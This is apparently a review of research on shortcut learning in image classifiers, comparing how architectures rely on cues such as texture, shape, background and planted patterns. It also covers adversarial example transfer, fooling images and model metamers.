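Some experiments remove a cue from the test images instead of making it conflict with another cue. This is easier, but the resulting images are unlike anything in the training set, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Others shuffle one cue among the test images. If accuracy then drops to chance, the network was using only that cue, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network was ignoring it.

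### Predictivity and availability

A network does not always use the cue that gives the right label most often. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They built artificial data in which each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue. The predictivity of a cue is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. They set it to 0.9 for the core cue and to 0.9 or less for the shortcut. The network doesn't receive the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

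x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions in the 100-dimensional space. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it any more reliable, so the ratio α_s/α_c controls the shortcut's relative availability.

Some use of the shortcut is sensible here, since even the best possible classifier combines both cues. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an optimal classifier, on 900 test points that cover the combinations of z_s and z_c evenly. Let A_s be the share of points where the classifier's answer has the same sign as z_s, minus the share where it has the opposite sign, and define A_c in the same way for z_c. Then

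reliance = |A_s| − |A_c|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

If the cues are equally predictive, the optimal classifier follows each on 75% of the points, so its reliance is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A network that follows the shortcut on 90% of the points and the core cue on 60% has a reliance of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its shortcut bias is also 0.6.

Hermann and colleagues found that fully connected networks preferred the more available of two equally predictive cues. When the shortcut was available enough, the networks preferred it even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut scaled up 64 times and a predictivity of 0.85, the bias toward the shortcut was larger in deeper networks. It was also larger in networks with standard nonlinear units than in networks with linear units trained on the same data from the same starting weights.

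The strength of a bias can also change which cue a network relies on most. In the depth experiment, the core cue was more predictive than the shortcut, so the optimal classifier relied on it more. A network with a small bias towards the shortcut would do the same, but one with a large enough bias would rely more on the shortcut. Two architectures can therefore rely mainly on different cues even if both are biased towards the shortcut.

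Hermann and colleagues then drew the two numbers as the colours of a circle and a square and trained ResNet-18 on the pictures. The network was biased towards the larger object. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle even when its colour was the less predictive cue. They suggest this bias is why networks often rely on the background of a photograph, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

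Hermann and Lampinen's earlier paper, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), varied the cues' difficulty instead of their size. They gave a fully connected network lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from the first 16 digits, but the hard cue, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or computation, which no single linear layer can do. The network preferred the easy cue even when that cue was right 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90%.

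A cue's availability depends partly on the network, even before training. Hermann and Lampinen made pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, and trained a linear classifier to identify the letters from the activations of untrained networks. The classifier was right more than 60% of the time with AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 25% of the time with ResNet-50, while chance was 4.3%.

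### The order of preference among reliable cues

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer residual network and a vision transformer on images of simple coloured objects in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. All three networks relied most on colour, with an unbiased accuracy near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer used only colour, so their accuracy for every other cue was at the floor of 33%. The residual network also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order.

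The test can't rank the other cues when they all score at the floor, so Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment without colour. Scale became the dominant cue, and the order of the remaining cues did not change.

When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label in photographs of faces, the three architectures again relied on the cues in the same order, most on ethnicity and least on age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on matching images, so the networks were probably also using some cue that the researchers had not labelled.

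Each experiment used ten random initialisations, and the results varied little between them, so the shared order of cues is unlikely to be due to chance. The residual network's weaker colour preference is harder to interpret. That network has roughly 270,000 weights, compared with about 5 million in the transformer and 60 million in the fully connected network. The transformer also used a different optimiser from the other two. The order of cues was the same despite these differences, but any of them could explain the difference in strength.

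Hermann and Lampinen matched the training settings more closely, training AlexNet, a plain convolutional network, and ResNet-50 with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. When colour and shape both predicted the label, a linear classifier could decode colour from the trained networks' activations much more accurately than shape. When shape and texture both predicted the label, it could decode shape more accurately than texture.

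The order was the same in both networks, and it matched how easily the classifier could decode each cue before training. This measures what a network represents rather than what its answers depend on, but a cue that has nearly vanished from the last layers can't influence the answers much.

The images evidently affect which cue comes first, so this order is not a fixed property of the two architectures. Hermann and Lampinen note that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify photographs by texture more than by shape, the reverse of what happened with their artificial objects.

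### Complete reliance on the simpler cue

The strongest evidence for a shared preference comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which used collages of an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every collage in one class paired a 0 with a photograph of a car, and every collage in the other paired a 1 with a photograph of a truck. Each half predicted the label, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

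The researchers trained four convolutional networks with different designs: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They then shuffled one half of the collages at a time and measured how well each network's scores still separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Photographs shuffled | Digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
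| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks used the digits and ignored the photographs, and two other pairs of digits and photographs gave the same result. Every network was trained with the same settings and scored perfectly on ordinary test collages, so differences in training settings or accuracy could not have hidden a difference between architectures. But because every network relied entirely on the digits, the test could not show whether some architectures favor them more strongly than others. More evenly matched cues might have revealed a difference.

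Shah and colleagues also made data without images, to control exactly how simple each cue was. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which predicted the label perfectly. A single cut-off on the first number separated the classes. Using any of the other 49 took four cut-offs, because the classes alternated across five intervals. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the first number. Without the simple cue, networks learned the harder ones and reached 100% accuracy.

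Shah and colleagues also searched for a single small change to the inputs that would flip a network's answers on many of them at once. This change was essentially the same for all three types of network, and over 99% of it fell on the simple number. The result goes beyond agreement on test data because it compares how the networks respond to inputs pushed away from the training data in a chosen direction.

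Networks can rely on the simpler cue alone even when this makes them less accurate. In one version of the experiment, the simple number predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each complex number, now with seven intervals, always did. Fully connected networks of six sizes still used only the simple number and got about 95% of new examples right. These were the best results the researchers found after searching over the learning rate, batch size and two other settings.

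### When architectures rely on different cues

Two later experiments found that architecture makes a large difference, but they disagree about which architecture is more prone to shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) pasted a 4-by-4-pixel white square into each training image, at a different position for each class. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After training, they tested each network on images with and without the square and used the difference in accuracy to measure its reliance on the shortcut.

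All three architectures had nearly perfect accuracy when the square was present. Without it, vision transformers lost the most accuracy on all four datasets, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, planted a texture instead. They drew handwritten digits with patterned strokes and varied how often the pattern matched the digit during an early stage of training. In the results described here, the later stage was one pass through strongly biased images. They then tested two small networks, one convolutional and one that uses attention between image patches, on digits drawn with another digit's pattern.

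| Network | Pattern matches digit in early training | Answer follows the digit | Answer follows the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 25% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Convolutional | 75% | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| Patch attention | 25% | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Patch attention | 100% | 48.0% | 40.1% |

Here the convolutional network relied more on the pattern than the attention network did. When the pattern was perfectly reliable, the convolutional network mainly followed it, while the attention network followed the digit slightly more often than the pattern.

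The difference in shortcuts could explain why the two studies disagree. Suhail and Sethi's cue is a position, which is harder for a convolutional network to use than for the other two designs. Park and colleagues' cue is a small pattern that repeats along the stroke, which small filters and averaging pick up most easily. If so, architectures differ in which cues they can easily use, not in how prone they are to shortcuts in general. Planting both cues for the same set of networks would test this directly, but no one has done so yet.

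Both comparisons also have weaknesses that could produce a difference on their own. Suhail and Sethi do not report matching the networks for size or measuring their accuracy when trained without the square. Suppose a vision transformer and a plain convolutional network like those Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 learned to recognise objects as well as they normally do, but also used the square to classify every image correctly. Removing the square would lower the transformer's accuracy by about 33 percentage points and the convolutional network's by about 15, because the transformer normally makes more errors. But differences in normal accuracy can't explain the whole ranking. Mao and colleagues' fully connected networks made even more errors than their transformers, yet Suhail and Sethi found fully connected networks less reliant on the square.

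In the digit experiment, the attention network was probably just better at recognising digits. When the pattern was rarely informative, it classified 95.4% of the conflicting images correctly, compared with 63.3% for the convolutional network. About 23% of the convolutional network's answers matched neither the digit nor the pattern. A shortcut can improve accuracy more when a network is worse at using the intended cue.

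Suhail and Sethi found that higher learning rates and longer training made all three architectures rely more on the square. Tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture could therefore create or hide a difference in reliance.

Park and colleagues also changed the order in which a network saw different kinds of data, and this had a larger effect than architecture. On a simpler task with four shapes and four textures, a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer relied almost entirely on texture after ordinary training, getting only 5.6% and 3.8% of the conflicting images right. When the convolutional network first trained on images with random textures, its score on conflicting images rose to 81.2%, with almost the same accuracy on matching images. The transformer reached 64.3% after first training on a mixture of images that emphasised structure, such as outlines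 and silhouettes.

### Changing only the activation function

Architectures differ in many ways at once, so it's useful to change a single part. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues changed only the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

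They represented the activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points and improved it by repeating two steps:

1. They trained a fully connected network from new random weights, with the activation function held fixed.
2. They adjusted the points of the function to reduce the trained network's error on a separate validation set.

For the shortcut experiment, they used collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this time with ten classes. In the training set, each half of the collage predicted the label. They made two validation sets, one in which only the digit was informative and one in which only the photograph was, and used each to obtain an activation function. They then trained new networks with each function on the ambiguous training collages.

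With ReLU, the network used only the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photographs were informative. The activation function tuned for photographs shifted the network towards the photographs, and the one tuned for digits shifted it towards the digits. Teney and colleagues used the same training collages each time and kept the settings they had tuned for ReLU. Gradient descent on these data therefore does not inevitably produce a preference for the digits.

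The shift was only partial, because accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on collages where only the photograph predicted the label. The shift also required early stopping, because with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits.

Shah and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained fully connected networks on their lists of numbers, combining each of four activation functions (ReLU, two of its variants and the S-shaped tanh) with each of three optimisers. The networks relied entirely on the simplest cue in all twelve combinations.

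Differences in design can explain this. Shah and colleagues compared standard activation functions, none designed to favour the complex cue. Teney and colleagues searched for a function that favoured it, using validation data that revealed which cue they wanted. They also kept the weights from whichever training step scored best on validation data, which again favoured that cue, whereas Shah and colleagues trained until the training error was very small or for 500 passes through the data. The two studies also used different data, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed. An activation function can change the cue a network uses, but the standard choices may be too similar for this to happen in practice.

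### Backgrounds in photographs

The Waterbirds dataset is a more natural version of the two-cue design. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with most water birds over water and most land birds over land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies least accurately.

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on such images, in which the bird's type gave the right label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these images improved when they enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or turned the background grey. This fits their results with circles and squares, since each change makes the background less available.

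Comparisons of architectures on such data usually start from pretrained networks, so pretraining can also affect the results. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, used three such datasets and found vision transformers more robust than popular convolutional networks when the transformers had been pretrained on enough data. They attribute this to better generalisation from the few training examples in which the shortcut fails. But if the advantage depends on the amount of pretraining, it could come as much from the pretraining as from attention.

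*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) compared recent convolutional networks and transformers of similar size, about 20 to 30 million weights. The best convolutional network and the best transformer both had a worst-group accuracy of roughly 52% on Waterbirds. The paper's standard ResNet-50 classified 81.1% of all test images correctly but only 34.4% in one group. With two classes, accuracy below 50% means that the network followed the background more often than the bird.

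The two studies may disagree because they chose different networks. Ghosal and colleagues compared transformers with the convolutional networks in common use at the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues included newer convolutional designs and controlled for size. A gap between an older convolutional network and a transformer could reflect several years of improvements in design and training unrelated to attention.

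Training also has an effect when the architecture stays the same. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removed one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the output changed, to see whether a network depended on the object or its surroundings. On ImageNet, vision transformers of the same design relied on the surroundings to substantially different degrees, depending on whether they had learned from labels or from the images alone.

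Pretraining does not prevent a network's final layer from learning a shortcut. Park and colleagues froze six pretrained networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and trained a linear classifier on each network's features for CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with a texture. For comparison, they also trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels. On images where the texture and the object indicated different labels, an average of 4.9% of answers followed the texture if it had matched the label no more often than chance in training, and 85.5% did if it had always matched. The classifiers used the texture even though the features still contained enough information to recognise the objects.

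### What the comparisons held equal

The studies differ in how far they isolate the architecture. The table covers those that planted a cue and compared designs directly.

| Study and designs | Same main cue? | Difference in strength | What the researchers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues: fully connected, residual, transformer | yes | residual network less extreme | starting from random weights, but not optimiser or size |
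| Hermann and Lampinen: AlexNet, ResNet-50 | yes | measured only in internal features | training settings, but not size |
| Shah and colleagues: four convolutional networks | yes | none, since reliance was total | training settings and accuracy, but not size |
| Suhail and Sethi: convolutional, fully connected, transformer | not tested with conflicting cues | transformer most reliant, convolutional least | no matching of size reported |
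| Park and colleagues: convolutional and patch attention, on digits | no, when the pattern was fully reliable | convolutional more reliant | same data, but unequal skill at the digits |
| Hermann and colleagues: fully connected, varying depth and units | depends on the balance of the cues | more bias with depth and nonlinear units | data and training settings |
| Teney and colleagues: fully connected, varying the activation function | no | partial shift | data, size and training settings |

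When one cue is much simpler than the other, every architecture relies mainly on the same one, even if the networks differ in size by a factor of 200. Architectures differ in their main cue when the cues are more evenly balanced, or when researchers search for a design that favours the harder cue.

All the evidence suggests that plain and residual networks share a main cue. AlexNet and ResNet-50 ranked colour, shape and texture in the same order. GoogLeNet, which has no skip connections, ignored the photographs in the collages, as ResNet-50 did. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 photographs with a texture laid over them. After 48 passes through strongly biased data, 100.0% of the answers on conflicting images followed the texture, averaged over both networks and three seeds, so the two networks cannot have differed noticeably.

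None of these pairs differs only in skip connections, and in two of them the networks relied entirely on the shortcut, so a modest effect of skip connections on the strength of that reliance could have gone unnoticed. To measure this effect, one could train the same convolutional network with and without skip connections on two cues of nearly equal availability, where even a small difference in bias would change which cue the network relies on.

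## Tests with altered and artificial images

Most image classifiers learn from ordinary photographs without planted cues. To find out what such a network relies on, researchers have to alter the test images. They can make two natural cues conflict, remove one, or have a computer search for an image that produces a chosen output.

### Shape against texture

In the best-known of these tests, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one picture with the textures of another. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks they tested had classified the original pictures correctly.

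Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, but all four networks usually chose the texture.

| Network | Skip connections | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | no | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The three networks without skip connections differ from one another by up to 25.7 percentage points, and the residual network falls within their range. If skip connections affect the preference, the effect is too small to see among the other differences. Because the table includes only one copy of each network, it does not show how much the figures would vary between seeds.

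The training data had a much larger effect than the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. This 59-point increase is more than twice the largest gap between any two of the four architectures.

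An architecture can still prevent a network from using a cue. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image only in small patches, so they can't learn how distant parts fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard ResNet-50. On the repainted images, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. Small patches evidently contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn overall shape, even when its architecture allows it.

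Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, gave the same kind of test to four vision transformers and one residual network. The transformers chose the shape more often. They also tended more to fail on the same images as people, as measured by kappa. But the residual network was closer to people in which categories it mistook for which others. The shape score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so it misses most of these confusions.

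Further training on rotated, blurred and recoloured photographs made both the transformers and the residual network choose shape more often, but it made the residual network's mistakes less like people's. Two networks with the same shape score may therefore make quite different mistakes. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of attention, because the transformers were several times larger than the only residual network tested.

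### Problems with the texture score

The score depends on which answers the networks can give. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the original images. When the networks could choose any ImageNet class, they gave the shape's class for 4% of the images and the texture's class for 21%. When the researchers restricted the possible answers, the networks gave the shape's class for 20% and the texture's class for 30%. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 16% matched the shape in the first case and 40% in the second, although the networks and images were the same.

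Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise other objections. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. The transferred textures also include colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them favour shape.

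Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the blocks, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered images.

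| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
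| Swin (transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The claim about local shape is less secure than it looks, because the alterations differ in strength. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

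Comparisons down a single column don't have this problem. Modern training raised ResNet-50's score after the 6-by-6 shuffle by 34.2 points, to 1.8 points below the vision transformer's. Some of that gain may come from practice with altered images, since modern training often blanks out or mixes parts of images. Training can't fully explain the differences in scores, because EfficientNet scored even lower than the ResNet-50 with basic training.

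The subject of the images also affects which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues used ResNet-50 and basic training throughout, and found that networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, those for medical images more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately, in classes that people and networks recognise easily. A network scored 1 for an image if it ranked the correct class first among all the ImageNet classes, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and 1/100 if it ranked it hundredth. Texture's share of ResNet-50's score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old test. The two tests measure different things, however. The new one measures how well a network can use each cue alone, and a network that uses both equally well might still follow texture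 when they conflict.

The new test also showed differences among transformers. Swin, which compares nearby patches first and then gradually more distant ones, and CMT, which adds convolutions, were both more sensitive to shape than the standard vision transformer. On the old test, CMT's shape preference was about the same as the standard transformer's, and Swin's was weaker. Knowing whether a network uses convolution or attention is therefore not enough to predict how it uses shape.

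### Changing the background

Researchers can also take networks trained on ordinary photographs and test them on images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, as in Waterbirds. Pasting leaves rough edges, which could lower accuracy by themselves. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) allowed for this by comparing two kinds of pasted image, one with a background taken from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. The images covered nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles.

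Five networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6.0 to 13.6 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds. Five others, trained only on pictures from the nine classes, lost 12.6 to 22.0 points. In both groups, the network that was least accurate on ordinary images lost the most, so the differences within each group may reflect how well the networks recognise objects more than any particular design feature.

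A single architecture can rely on backgrounds more or less depending on its training. When Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with random backgrounds, it became almost equally accurate on both kinds of pasted image. ResNet-50 also relied less on backgrounds after training on all of ImageNet than after training on the nine classes. The larger number of images and the finer classes explained only a small part of this difference, and the rest remains unexplained.

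Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, asked whether accuracy falls steadily as the background becomes less appropriate. They needed a numerical distance between the pasted object's class and the class that the background photograph originally showed. A classifier's last layer has one list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike to the network tend to have similar lists. For classes i and j with weight lists u_i and u_j, the distance is

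D_ij = 1 − cos(u_i, u_j)

where the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten networks, after putting the networks on a common scale, and made about 954,000 pasted images that covered the whole range.

All 35 networks tested became less accurate as the backgrounds became more distant, losing 9 to 19 points between the nearest and the farthest. The networks included convolutional networks with and without skip connections, vision transformers, and a network trained to match images with captions. The average loss was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each object and background and for the object's size and position.

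Because a distance taken from the networks' own weights might guarantee this result, Bersch and colleagues replaced it with one based on three other networks that had first learned from unlabeled images. Accuracy still fell, by 12.0 points on average, and largely the same networks lost the most. But when the researchers measured distance by the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again. The networks share a sensitivity to one visual kind of relatedness between classes.

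The study does not report whether the networks failed on the same images.

The networks also differed in how well they identified the missing object from its background alone. Six representative networks were right 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. BEiT, a family of transformers, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, scored highest, while older convolutional networks scored lower, so the scores did not divide according to whether a network used convolution or attention.

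### Small changes that mislead several networks

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network give the background's class. A search that can change every pixel succeeds even more easily, and the changes can be too small for a person to notice. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example.

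The usual method for altering an image to mislead a network computes how the network's error depends on each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Many such changes also mislead networks that were not used in the calculation. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Szegedy and colleagues first examined this transfer in 2014, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a year later that it occurs because the changes line up closely with a network's weights.

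A linear classifier shows how this could work. Suppose its logit is a weighted sum of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. Moving every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92, enough to change the answer for an image with a logit of 3. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size and also gives the image a logit of 3. If its weights have the same sign as the first classifier's at 90% of the pixels, the same change lowers its logit by 3.1 and its answer changes too. If the signs match at only 75%, its logit falls by 2.0 and its answer stays the same. Doubling the change to each pixel would lower the logit by 3.9 in the 75% case, which is enough to change that answer as well. Transfer therefore depends on the size of the change as well as on how similar the networks are.

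Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used transfer to measure similarity between networks. They took images that both networks classified correctly, computed misleading changes for each network, and counted how often these misled the other. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their score is the natural logarithm of the percentage misled, converted back to a percentage in the table. The single-architecture baselines are for ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer.

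| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimisation settings, such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as the kind of labels and image alterations | 26% | 31% |

The average across 69 networks of different designs was 15%. Unlike the texture and background tests, this comparison has a seed baseline, and the gap between 15% and nearly 70% is far too large to be due to random starting weights.

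Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks more different than training does. However, changing the training regime alone accounts for more than half of the drop from the seed baseline to 15%, whether the drop is measured in percentages or logarithms. The 69 networks also differed partly in how they were trained, so architecture alone doesn't explain the rest of the drop. They didn't differ much in skill, though, since all had accuracies between 79% and 83%.

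Hwang and colleagues found that a network's basic type (convolutional, transformer or MLP-like) predicted similarity better than any other part of its design. The design of the first layer, which determines how the image enters the network, predicted similarity about as well as the activation function did. One group of similar networks included Swin, which uses attention, and ConvNeXt, which uses convolution. Both start by cutting the image into 4-by-4-pixel patches. The study did not include AlexNet, VGG or GoogLeNet, which lack skip connections, so it provides little evidence about how skip connections affect similarity.

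Other studies also find weaker transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. Changes made with a method called *NAT* (2025) misled 16 architectures 84.0% of the time on average. Changes computed with a VGG-16 misled seven transformers only 25.0% of the time, but 53.5% when the attacker could try 40 different changes per image. For medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. The studies used different attacks and tasks, so comparisons between them mean little.

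Transfer can also be more successful in one direction than the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that changes computed on a vision transformer misled the convolutional Inception-v3 much more often than changes computed on Inception-v3 misled the transformer. In the linear example, this would happen if one classifier gave the image a logit of 3 and the other a logit of 5, even with the same overlap between their weights. Hwang and colleagues average the two directions, which hides such differences.

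### Why the changes transfer

Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that photographs contain what they called non-robust features, faint patterns that do predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy favors using them. Two networks with different designs trained on the same photographs would learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses the patterns would mislead both.

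In one experiment, researchers altered training images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns, a kind of shortcut feature, that are useful on real photographs.

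If standard networks share non-robust features, image changes that mislead them should work poorly on networks that have learned to avoid such features. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) provide relevant evidence from adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify altered images correctly. They computed changes of up to 16 levels per pixel with four small networks and applied them to eight larger ones. The table gives the larger networks' accuracy on the altered images, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

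| Changes computed with | Applied to standard networks | Applied to adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Image changes made to mislead standard networks worked worse on adversarially trained ones, as the explanation predicts. But changes made to mislead one adversarially trained network worked very well on others. Awad and colleagues suggest that these networks all depend on similar visible parts of objects, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, so misleading one requires changing features that the others also use.

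Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell to 9.0% when both networks were convolutional and to 12.0% for the single pair of transformers. Together with the overall average, these figures imply an accuracy of about 22% for pairs with one network from each family. Adversarial training therefore makes networks more alike but does not remove the difference between the families.

### Meaningless images with confident labels

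A search can also start from random noise instead of a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that people could not recognise but that convolutional networks assigned to familiar classes with over 99% confidence. Some looked like static and others like abstract patterns.

Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, did the same with other architectures. They trained fully connected networks with one, two and six layers on MNIST, and adapted two vision transformers to the same digits. For every digit and every network, they found an image that the network classified as that digit with a probability of at least 0.9. The images for the single-layer network looked slightly like digits, but those for the deeper networks and the transformers looked like noise.

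For the transformers, they started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted it, using the network's derivatives, until the output matched the target. For the fully connected networks, they worked backwards from the desired output, one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a constant. Once they had found an input that gave the right result, they added a random vector s with

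Ws = 0

which leaves the layer's result unchanged because W(x + s) = Wx. The set of all such vectors is the layer's null space. A single layer that turns 784 pixels into ten class scores has a null space of at least 774 dimensions, so its output is blind to most of the ways in which an image can vary.

These experiments show that every design tested so far accepts some meaningless images. They don't show how common such images are, because a search can succeed even if its target is extremely rare. Liu and colleagues' sampler estimates how common they are. The experiments also don't show that different designs accept the same meaningless images, because Pattichis and colleagues did not test the images found for one network on the others.

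### Differences in what networks ignore

The null space suggests how networks can share a weakness and still compute different functions. Take two classifiers of three-pixel images, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

logit A = x₁ + x₂ − 1

logit B = x₁ + x₃ − 1

If the second and third pixels are always equal in the training data, the two classifiers give identical outputs on every training image and on every test image from the same source.

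For the image (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), both logits are 0.2. A change computed to mislead A lowers the first two pixels. Lowering each by 0.21 reduces A's logit to −0.22 and B's to −0.01. The change transfers to B because both classifiers use the first pixel, but B's logit falls less because B ignores the second. A ignores the third pixel, so setting it to 0 in the original image leaves A's logit at 0.2, while B's falls to −0.4.

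The altered image (0.6, 0.6, 0) is a metamer of the original for A, a different image that A responds to in the same way. Feather and colleagues made such images for full-size networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They chose a layer, recorded its activations for a natural image, and adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Everything the network computes after that layer is then nearly the same too, including the predicted class.

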